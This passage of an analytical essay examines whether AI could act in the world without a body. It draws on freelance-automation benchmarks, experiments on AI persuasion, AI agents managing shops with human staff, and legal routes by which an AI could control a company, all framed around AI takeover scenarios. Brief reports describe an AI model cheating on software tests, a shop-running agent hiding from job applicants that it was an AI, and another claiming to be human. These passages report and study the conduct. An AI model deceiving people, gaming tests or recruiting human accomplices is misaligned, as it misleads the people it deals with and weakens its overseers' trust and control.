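A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges often fail to. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its scores for older agents matched the human scores. The automated judge then accepted 17.9% of projects by GPT-5.5 and 18.8% of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, while people accepted only 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the agents in nearly the right order. Customers who want to replace freelancers with agents will therefore have to pay someone competent to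 inspect the results. Software work needs inspection too. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the testing nonprofit METR caught a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product. It completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six, most of them small. Manus would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that the professionals charged for the whole set, or 1.2%.

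Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, in July 2026. (Early reports, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave 16.1%.) Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A day later it topped the ranking with 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

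| Date of ranking | Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Google's Gemini Argon | 17.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
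| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page gives no margin of error. With 240 projects, chance could move a score near 20% by about five points either way. That could account for the order of the four agents between 17% and 22%, but not for the jump to 41.3%.

Some of the rise comes from giving the agents more time, money, tools and feedback. At launch, many of the agents had an hour per project, and producing a deliverable cost $2.34 on average. By July each agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip when it needed one and more than 30 professional programs for design, video, music and documents. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client might, and the first revised it until the second accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

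Better models still seem to account for most of the progress. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) suspected that the first round had understated what agents could do, but noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the researchers lengthened the time limit and installed more software. The three agents tested in July scored from 6.3% to 15.8%, even though they worked under much the same conditions apart from the budget.

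Welingelichte Kringen reports that the Center for AI Safety has said the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The first claim fits the figures, since four doublings take 2.5% to 40% and the two rankings are a little over twelve months apart. But the score can't keep doubling, because one more doubling would bring it to about 83% and a second would take it past 100%. The best agent has also failed the remaining projects, so they may be harder than the ones it has already done.

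### What goes wrong

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' reasons from roughly 400 evaluations of the first agents. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and contradictions between files in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one fault. One agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others drew childlike pictures from basic shapes or showed a house whose appearance changed between views.

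Agents did best on jobs where a model can produce the whole result directly as sound, image or text. Even the first agents matched professionals on some audio jobs, such as making sound effects for an old-fashioned video game or separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment. They also did well at logos, advertisements, written reports and collecting data from websites. Manus, for example, used a client's pictures of food to make two acceptable Halloween advertisements for Facebook.

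The hardest projects are those with many files that must be consistent with each other, such as building plans or a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. Agents succeed at some programming projects but not others. They could write code for an interactive chart early on, while the games they built often worked but looked amateurish.

Many of these failures happen because the agent can't properly check its own work. A person designing a house turns the 3D model around on the screen, notices that a wall has moved and fixes it. An agent must operate the design program through screenshots and mouse clicks, and then see what is wrong. Agents did this so poorly in 2025 that GPT-5 performed better when it worked only by typed commands than when it could use the screen and mouse. The internet connection supplied everything these projects required, so the AI was limited by its perception,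 judgement and skill with the software.

Another measure, METR's time horizon, is how long a skilled person needs for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of 16 hours or more. METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which are mostly software work.

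The idea that tasks are harder for AI when they take people longer does not carry over to freelance projects. On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate is about the same, or slightly higher, on projects that took professionals longer. The Center for AI Safety gives the example of transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly but agents in July could not. Those agents did finish, in minutes, some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours. A model's long time horizon in software is therefore poor evidence that it can draw a floor plan.

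### Finishing projects and holding a job

Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared the Remote Labor Index with two similar benchmarks and argued that even a perfect score would not show that AI can replace remote workers. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing, that take a professional about seven hours. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, uses tasks of about two hours from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and places the relevant files among irrelevant ones. In February 2026 the top scores were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, so any single figure for what AI could do then mostly reflected the kind of work tested.

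Their main objection to all three is that the agent gets one fixed set of instructions and all the material it needs, and hands in its work once. An employee has to find out what the boss wants, ask again when the answer is vague, remember what the company promised another customer and revise the work after criticism. Brand and Burnham accept that self-contained projects are more realistic for freelancers than for office staff. They expect AI that scores highly to change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers who use AI already do.

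Epoch has since tried agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. These tasks require an agent to gather context and use the organisation's tools. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average. A report that meets two thirds of its criteria may still be unusable, so this does not mean the models finished 65% of the tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Epoch is one small employer with unusual work, but its results support Brand and Burnham's objection, because Fable 5.2 fell short of that standard despite completing 41.3% of the freelance projects.

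When the benchmark launched, Scale AI, one of its creators, wrote that the data did not support fears of imminent, widespread automation and that the immediate effect would be to assist workers. A year later, the Center for AI Safety, another of its creators, suggested that AI might soon automate all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues also argue that an AI that could do all present remote work, without special preparation for the test, would probably have skills general enough to learn the new jobs that displaced workers moved into. Electronic calculators, by contrast, replaced the people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs those people took next. The argument is plausible, but "all present remote work" has to include dealing with clients and colleagues and handling long-running duties, which the benchmark leaves out.

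### How many jobs a connection can reach

In *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020), the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that 37% of jobs in the United States can be done entirely from home. Because these jobs pay more than average, they account for 46% of wages.

Dingel and Neiman used O*NET, a government-sponsored database built partly from surveys that ask American workers what their jobs involve. They ruled out an occupation if the answers showed that it had to be done in a particular place, for example because most people in it worked outdoors every day, or because handling objects or operating vehicles was very important. They assumed the remaining occupations could be done from home, and used employment statistics to count the people in them. They regarded the result as an upper bound. It includes nearly all teachers, for instance, though many pupils learned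 less than usual when schools moved online during the pandemic.

Newer figures measure slightly different things. Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, counted tasks instead of whole jobs in *The Economic Consequences of Automating Remote Work* (2025) and estimated that people could do about 34% of them remotely. In *The Evolution of Work from Home* (2023), the economists José María Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis found that Americans actually worked 28% of their paid days at home.

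An AI that did every remote job as well as the best freelancer still could not do most American jobs, unless it hired people for the physical part or took control of machinery through a network.

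## Changing what people think and do by conversation

The Remote Labor Index left out work that depends on conversation, yet Ord and Karnofsky both assume that an AI could talk people into helping it. Researchers can easily test part of this assumption by having an AI and a skilled person each try to change a stranger's mind in a chat window, then measuring who changes it more.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares the persuasiveness of AI systems with that of debating champions and professional fundraisers. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, or the University of Oxford. They posted the paper in June 2026, before peer review, and later revised it to add a follow-up survey.

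### The contest

The participants were 6,923 adults who take paid surveys through the website Prolific, at about £12 an hour. In the first three experiments, each of them rated their agreement with one of ten statements about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation with an AI about a neutral topic. The conversations were typed and lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person. Afterwards they rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is how much more agreement rose, on average, after a conversation with a persuader than after a control conversation.

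The weakest human persuaders were ordinary Prolific users. A second group came from the top tenth of the 1,154 Prolific users who entered a tournament. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten statements by vote, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, earned £140 an hour and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The researchers compared these groups with several leading language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which they instructed to argue from facts.

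The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how far chance could plausibly have moved each figure.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific users | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
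| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI's own effect was about 13 points. It led on all ten issues, and no individual debater or Prolific user did reliably better. But many of them had only about eight conversations each, so the experiments could have missed a rare person who is more persuasive than the AI.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for another experiment after about eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their effect on the other person grew by only 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5), which may be chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7).

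The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, a canvasser or a control AI, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The June version of the paper described the AI as nearly three times as effective, and the revised figures put the ratio slightly above three. That ratio is only a rough guide because the canvassers' range is so wide, but the difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1) is well established. Somewhat more people donated after talking with the AI, and those who donated gave more.

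### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers added a slowed-down AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). The AI's advantage therefore depended on how much it could write in the time available. Because the researchers changed length and delay together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

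They think persuasion depends mostly on the number of claims that someone could check, such as a statistic or a date. The full-speed AI made about 37 of these per conversation and the slowed-down one about 12. Across all the groups of humans and AIs in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only four or five per conversation, in messages of about the same length as the slowed-down AI's, and were just as persuasive as it was. Humans may be more persuasive than AI with each fact they use.

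An earlier and much larger set of experiments gives firmer evidence about the effect of using facts, because it assigned the models' instructions at random. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, giving the models one of eight instructions. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models did worse than this second group when told to use either of two methods from research on human persuasion, appealing to the listener's moral values or deep canvassing, which relies on listening without judgement and exchanging personal experiences.

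In the 2025 experiments, helping a model tailor its arguments to each person, which many people have worried about, added only 0.43 points to its persuasive effect on average (0.22 to 0.64). The model was given the participant's opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, politics and other details. A simpler kind of tailoring may still matter, since any model in a conversation can respond to what the other person has just written. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But a conversation also contains far more words, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from responding.

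Fact-checking software, which the researchers tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate. Telling models to concentrate on facts made them less accurate. GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%, and GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, because telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that their partner had lied.

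In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The distinction is sound, but people can't inspect the reasons they are given at a rate of 37 claims in 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked all the participants to take part again. From the first three experiments, 2,782 people returned, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), which is not distinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers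 still had a detectable effect on what they gave.

Most of the change had therefore disappeared within a year. Much of the loss probably comes early, since only 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month in the 2025 experiments. An AI that talked to somebody every week might maintain or increase the effect, but the experiments did not test repeated conversations on the same subject. Such regular contact is much closer to how people use chatbots.

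### Getting an answer at all

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation and was being paid for it. Pay wasn't their only reason to keep talking, since participants in the 2025 experiments could stop after two turns without losing their fee and stayed for seven on average. But they had already sat down to do a survey, and they heard only one side of the issue.

Political campaigns have to win attention first. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at Vector Political, a firm that runs AI texting for Democratic candidates, says it sent over 3 million messages before the 2026 midterm elections and that these led to over 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2%, on the figures of a company with a service to sell. Suppose that each message went to a different person and that every conversation had the full effect measured in the laboratory. The average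 shift across everyone contacted would be

$$0.012 \times 13 \approx 0.16 \text{ points}.$$

The real conversations probably have less effect than that. Campaigns usually restrict the AI to material they have approved, which limits how many facts it can bring up. Vector also trains its agents in deep canvassing, one of the methods that did badly in the 2025 experiments.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the results of studies have not carried over into ordinary life. If every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects AI to decide elections soon. It is weaker evidence about what AI could do, because a shift of a fraction of a point would be very hard to detect in an election result. Campaigns have also barely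 started. Katie Harbath, a political consultant and former Facebook employee, told CBS News that they seemed to be still experimenting.

A low reply rate is also less of a problem for an AI looking for accomplices than for a candidate, who needs a large share of the voters. The AI might need only a few dozen people, and 1.2% of 3 million is 36,000.

### Voices, visits and friends

Typed debate favors the AI. A human debater who writes 54 words in 95 seconds averages 34 words a minute, including the time to read and think, whereas people speak at roughly 150. The AI can produce 294 words in under a second, but reading them aloud takes about two minutes, so it would lose most of its advantage in speech. If the AI wins by fitting more into the time, a spoken debate should be much closer, and the result for the slowed-down AI suggests that it might be a draw. Hackenburg and colleagues did not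 test speech, but they note that in earlier research on political messages, video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

Visiting someone in person can change what they do when a phone call doesn't. In *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* (2000), the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green described an experiment with about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut. Visits raised turnout by about nine percentage points among the people canvassers reached, while calls from a commercial phone bank had no detectable effect. Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects from visits, and some kinds of phone call do raise turnout. Still, people find it harder to ignore a stranger at the door than one on the phone, and they can ignore a text message more easily than either.

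The persuaders in the AI experiments were also strangers to the people they talked to. In *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout* (2021), Aaron Schein and colleagues estimated that a text from a friend before the 2018 midterms raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 15.3. The friend needed a shared history with the recipient, but not a body or many facts. An AI could build a similar history with someone who talks to it every day, but an experiment that uses a 14-minute conversation can't measure the effect of that history.

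### Costly acts and groups

People can change a number on a scale without spending anything, and the £1 in the donation experiment was money that participants had just been given. When the canvassers' firm worked for Save the Children, it got 22,583 people to give £824,297 of their own money, or about £36 each. Changing people's opinions also doesn't necessarily change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work which found that AI's effects on opinions and actions could be unrelated, and that conversations dense with facts were less effective at getting people to take political action. They therefore told the AI in the donation experiment to explain what a gift would achieve.

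In experiments before national elections in Canada and Poland, about one participant in ten changed which candidate they said they would vote for after talking to a chatbot. In the United States, about one in 25 did. David Rand, a senior researcher on the experiments, gave these results in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) and pointed out that people may not vote the way they say they will.

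Human criminals have shown that text can lead people to do very costly things. Americans reported losing $1.14 billion to romance scams in 2023, with a median loss of $2,000, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Many of the victims never met the person they were sending money to. So the lack of a body is not what prevents an AI from getting this kind of result. But a scammer typically spends weeks or months gaining one person's trust, and the persuasion experiments offer no evidence about whether an AI does that better than a person. (An AI with money can also pay people to act, which takes less persuading.)

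The experiments did not test leading a group in person. Suppose a building crew refuses to go back up a scaffold after an accident. The foreman has to see who is frightened and whom the others will follow, answer objections in front of everybody, and probably climb up first. An AI speaking through a phone could tell the crew everything about the repaired scaffold, but it would not share the risk it was asking them to take.

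## Running a shop with hired human staff

Since 2025, Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, has let language models run small businesses in which hired people do the physical work. It began with a self-service shop in an office and has since opened a boutique and a café with paid employees.

### The office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, started with $1,000. It searched the web for products, set prices, answered customers on the office messaging system and emailed Andon Labs, whose staff filled the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesalers, though Claudius wasn't told this.

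Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests but bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said it would keep the request in mind. It told people to pay into an account that did not exist, and at one point it claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand. It also sold tungsten cubes below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Its $1,000 shrank to less than $800, and the people carrying the boxes caused none of these losses.

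Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on newer models and gained customer records, stock-keeping tools and payment links. The shop expanded to New York and London, and the loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic partly credits procedures such as making Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. But Claudius was still willing to agree a price for onions months ahead, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958, and it offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A similar machine at the *Wall Street Journal* finished more than $1,000 in the red, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

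### Andon Market

The best-documented AI-run business with hired staff is Andon Market, a boutique on Union Street in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. Andon Labs took a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Andon Labs told Luna, which has no robot, to open a shop and make a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and works through email, a phone line, the card and the shop's security cameras, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026).

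Luna chose the stock, which includes books, candles, prints, board games and clothing with the shop's logo, and the assistants shelved it. Luna bought far too many scented candles. It also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put the 999 spares on sale. The logo is a smiling face, but Luna could not draw it the same way twice, and some printed goods show little more than a circle, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026).

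Luna also sets the prices, but nothing in the shop has a price label, so customers have to pick up a phone and ask. A mug costs $28. Luna bargains better than Claudius did. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a visitor who tried and failed to talk down the price of a $75 hoodie, although another customer got a free sweatshirt by offering to make a video about the shop. The shop can't sell anything when Luna is offline, as it was in June when John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs. The shop assistant was there but had no authority to take their money. They spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna and trying payment links that failed, and the mugs were broken when they arrived.

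To fit out the shop, Luna found painters and a contractor through the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because that country comes first in an alphabetical menu. A local artist, Melissa Ayr, negotiated directly with Luna over which of her pieces the shop would display and on what terms. Luna "sometimes struggled" with permits and people helped, according to Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, quoted in SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

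The shop has a website and a book club, but most of its publicity has come from press coverage. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, concedes that some customers come out of curiosity about the AI and that curiosity won't sustain a three-year lease. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thinks the shop has no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs.

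Luna advertised for staff on the job site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone or video call. Some got an offer after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI, on the grounds that doing so would "likely deter good applicants". When one candidate remarked that Luna's camera seemed to be off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

Luna sends staff their daily instructions through Slack, a workplace messaging program. It wrote the staff handbook, assigns tasks and asks for photographs of the shop. When it noticed a worker using a phone during a quiet hour, it tightened the handbook's phone rules, according to an NBC report cited by RetailWire. Luna has handled the rota less well. It failed to arrange cover for the opening weekend and had to email all the staff to ask someone to come in, and later mistakes closed the shop for several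 days.

In August, Luna became the first AI boss to fire a human, as far as Andon Labs knows. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training but had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote months earlier. Andon Labs asked it to look up the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after more guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. People then reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

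In Fortune (2026), Petersson describes businesses like this one as having no human "decision-makers". The dismissal fits that description poorly. But The Next Web overstates the human role when it claims that every important decision followed a human prompt, because Luna chose the stock and hired the staff without one.

### The money

Andon Market had lost about $13,000 by late April, according to bzh.life. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes a similar sum as money spent, some of which could have gone on unsold stock. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which its makers thought unlikely. The shop had not made a profit by mid-August.

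Luna calculated that the shop needs to earn about $500 a day to break even. The opening hours on Andon Market's website add up to 56 a week, and the assistants earn $22 to $24 an hour. With one assistant on duty, rent and wages alone come to

$$\frac{\$7{,}500 \times 12}{365} + \frac{56 \times \$23}{7} \approx \$247 + \$184 = \$431 \text{ a day}.$$

If Luna meant $500 in sales, that leaves $69 for stock, payroll taxes and electricity. A shop that pays half the selling price for its stock would need to sell about $860 of goods a day.

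The loss is still weak evidence about Luna's ability. Many new boutiques lose money at first, and Andon Labs did not open a second shop with a human manager for comparison. The shop was also under little pressure to succeed because, as its lead assistant told Axios, Luna's backers would cover the rent and running costs for three years.

### Checking work from a distance

Luna knows about the shop only through the cameras, the records and what the staff report. A photograph can show whether a shelf is full, but not whether the honey jars are sticky, the back room smells of damp, or somebody wrapped a mug well enough to survive the post.

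Mona, an AI agent that runs Andon Labs' café in Stockholm using Google's Gemini, obtained permits, found suppliers and recruited the baristas, but it ordered food badly. In its first week it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays these incidents and criticises Andon Labs for involving outsiders in its experiments. The café opened in mid-April, and by early May it had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to the Associated Press report in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026).

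The baristas contributed knowledge as well as physical work here. They knew what was in the kitchen and what happens to an egg in a hot oven, and they were willing to tell the AI agent managing them. The agent would have done worse if they had done exactly as it said.

Staff may also lie about what they have done, although nobody has reported this at either business. Suppose that skipping a job saves a worker effort worth $c$, that the manager discovers it with probability $p$, and that discovery costs the worker $L$ in pay or future work. A worker who cares only about money does the job if

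$$pL > c.$$

If skipping the cleaning saves a worker $20 worth of effort and getting caught costs them $100, the AI manager has to catch more than one skipped job in five to deter skipping. It can do this without watching everything, by asking for a photograph taken at a moment it chooses, comparing stock records with deliveries, or paying someone else to visit as a customer. These checks work well for an empty shelf but badly for hidden faults, such as poor wiring behind new plaster, which have almost no chance of being caught until something fails.

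A human manager working from another city with the same cameras faces the same inequality. Companies cope by sending an area manager round now and then, and by promoting people who have worked in a shop and know which tasks staff tend to skimp on. When the reports stop making sense, a human manager can also visit the shop, while Luna has to hire someone to look and then decide whether to believe them.

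But most of Luna's documented mistakes had little to do with distance. Someone managing the shop entirely by phone would have remembered the attendance policy and noticed that the painter was in Afghanistan. Luna had also been issuing warnings about the lateness for months, so it could detect that problem remotely. Its memory and judgement limited it on these tasks much more than its lack of a body did. Andon Labs' founders expect AI's memory and judgement to improve faster than robots, and think AI will probably replace the managers of manual workers before it replaces the workers.

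### Hiring strangers for errands

Luna found its staff through ordinary websites, but some marketplaces now cater to AI agents. The best known is RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026. People list their skills, city and hourly rate. An agent connects through a programming interface, searches the listings and messages someone or posts a "bounty", a job with a description and a fixed price. The site can hold the payment while the person does the job and uploads proof, usually a photograph. The agent then releases the money. At launch, payment was mainly in cryptocurrency.

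Tens of thousands of people signed up within days, by the site's own count, but there was much less work. Reece Rogers, a reporter at Wired, offered his services in February and heard from no agents, even after he cut his rate. He then applied for bounties. One that offered $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic's office turned out to be a publicity stunt for an AI start-up, and he ended up earning nothing.

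Pulak Mehta examined 303 bounties on the site in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) and found that 99 of them, or 33%, were posted through the programming interface. Even those may not have come from AI agents, because a person can write a short program that posts jobs. Some of the bounties were for help with fraud, impersonation or getting past identity checks, and the median price for such jobs was $25 per worker. Mehta counted the jobs posted, not how many were completed.

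Small jobs for strangers are also the hardest to check. A photograph is good proof that flowers reached a reception desk, but it wouldn't reliably show whether someone had tightened a bolt correctly. And when the fee is $25 and the worker never expects to deal with the same agent again, $L$ is little more than the fee and a bad rating.

### Whose name is on the lease

In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna says that Andon Labs Inc. owns the entire business, although the shop's website calls Andon Market "AI-owned" and gives Luna the title of owner. Andon Labs signed the lease and owes whatever Luna spends, because Luna uses the company's card. The company also employs the staff, guarantees their pay and handles personnel matters. When Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs settle the wages.

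Luna can still make binding deals. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviews it, and the contract binds whoever uses the software. That party can't shift responsibility to the program either. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

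Some legal roles require a human even when a machine has done the work. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist in Missouri, has tested this in courts around the world. He applied for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled against him in 2022 because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court read as a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in April 2023. The UK Supreme Court also ruled against him that December, and added that owning the machine did not entitle him to patents on what it produced. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether an application deserves one.

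Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing another of his systems as its author. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled in March 2025 that a copyrighted work must have a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear that case too, in March 2026. Both American rulings stand, though a refusal to hear an appeal does not mean the justices agree with the decision.

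These courts ruled that DABUS could not hold the legal position of inventor or author, but none found that it was incapable of inventing anything. They also left room for a person who uses AI as a tool to be the inventor or author if that person contributes enough. As with jury service, the obstacle to the universal claim here is legal status.

An AI may be able to own property and sign leases through a company, without a new law. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that an AI could already control a company. A person sets up a limited liability company (LLC) with themselves as its only member, the LLC equivalent of a shareholder. They adopt an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides.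 They transfer the program and some money to the company, then resign. The company then has no members but can own property, sue and sign contracts, and the program decides when it does so.

The model statute that Bayern relies on dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. He argues that an operating agreement can override this rule, because it is not on the statute's list of rules that no agreement may change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that this misreads the statutes and that their drafters never meant to permit companies without people. Bayern answered in 2019 that courts rarely strike down a company structure that complies with the wording of the law, and that his method needs to work in only one jurisdiction. Lynn LoPucki agreed in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies are possible, but warned that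 they would suit criminals and that states competing for registration fees would be slow to ban them.

No court appears to have ruled on a company of this kind. Scherer's reading seems closer to what the legislators intended, but Bayern's point that one jurisdiction is enough is hard to rebut. The arrangement is also less important because an AI with one cooperative human doesn't need it. Karnofsky's AIs have human allies who rent property in their own names, and Luna has the help of Andon Labs.

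An AI without such an ally would have practical problems even if Bayern is right about the law. American banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it. The AI could use a cryptocurrency wallet without giving a name, but a landlord letting a shop to a new company will often want a person to guarantee the rent.

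## Entering computer networks and reaching machinery through them

Luna could use only the accounts and equipment that Andon Labs gave it. In Ord's scenario, an AI takes what it needs by breaking into other people's computers. If those computers control machinery, the AI could also affect the physical world without a robot or hired help.

### A company network built for attack

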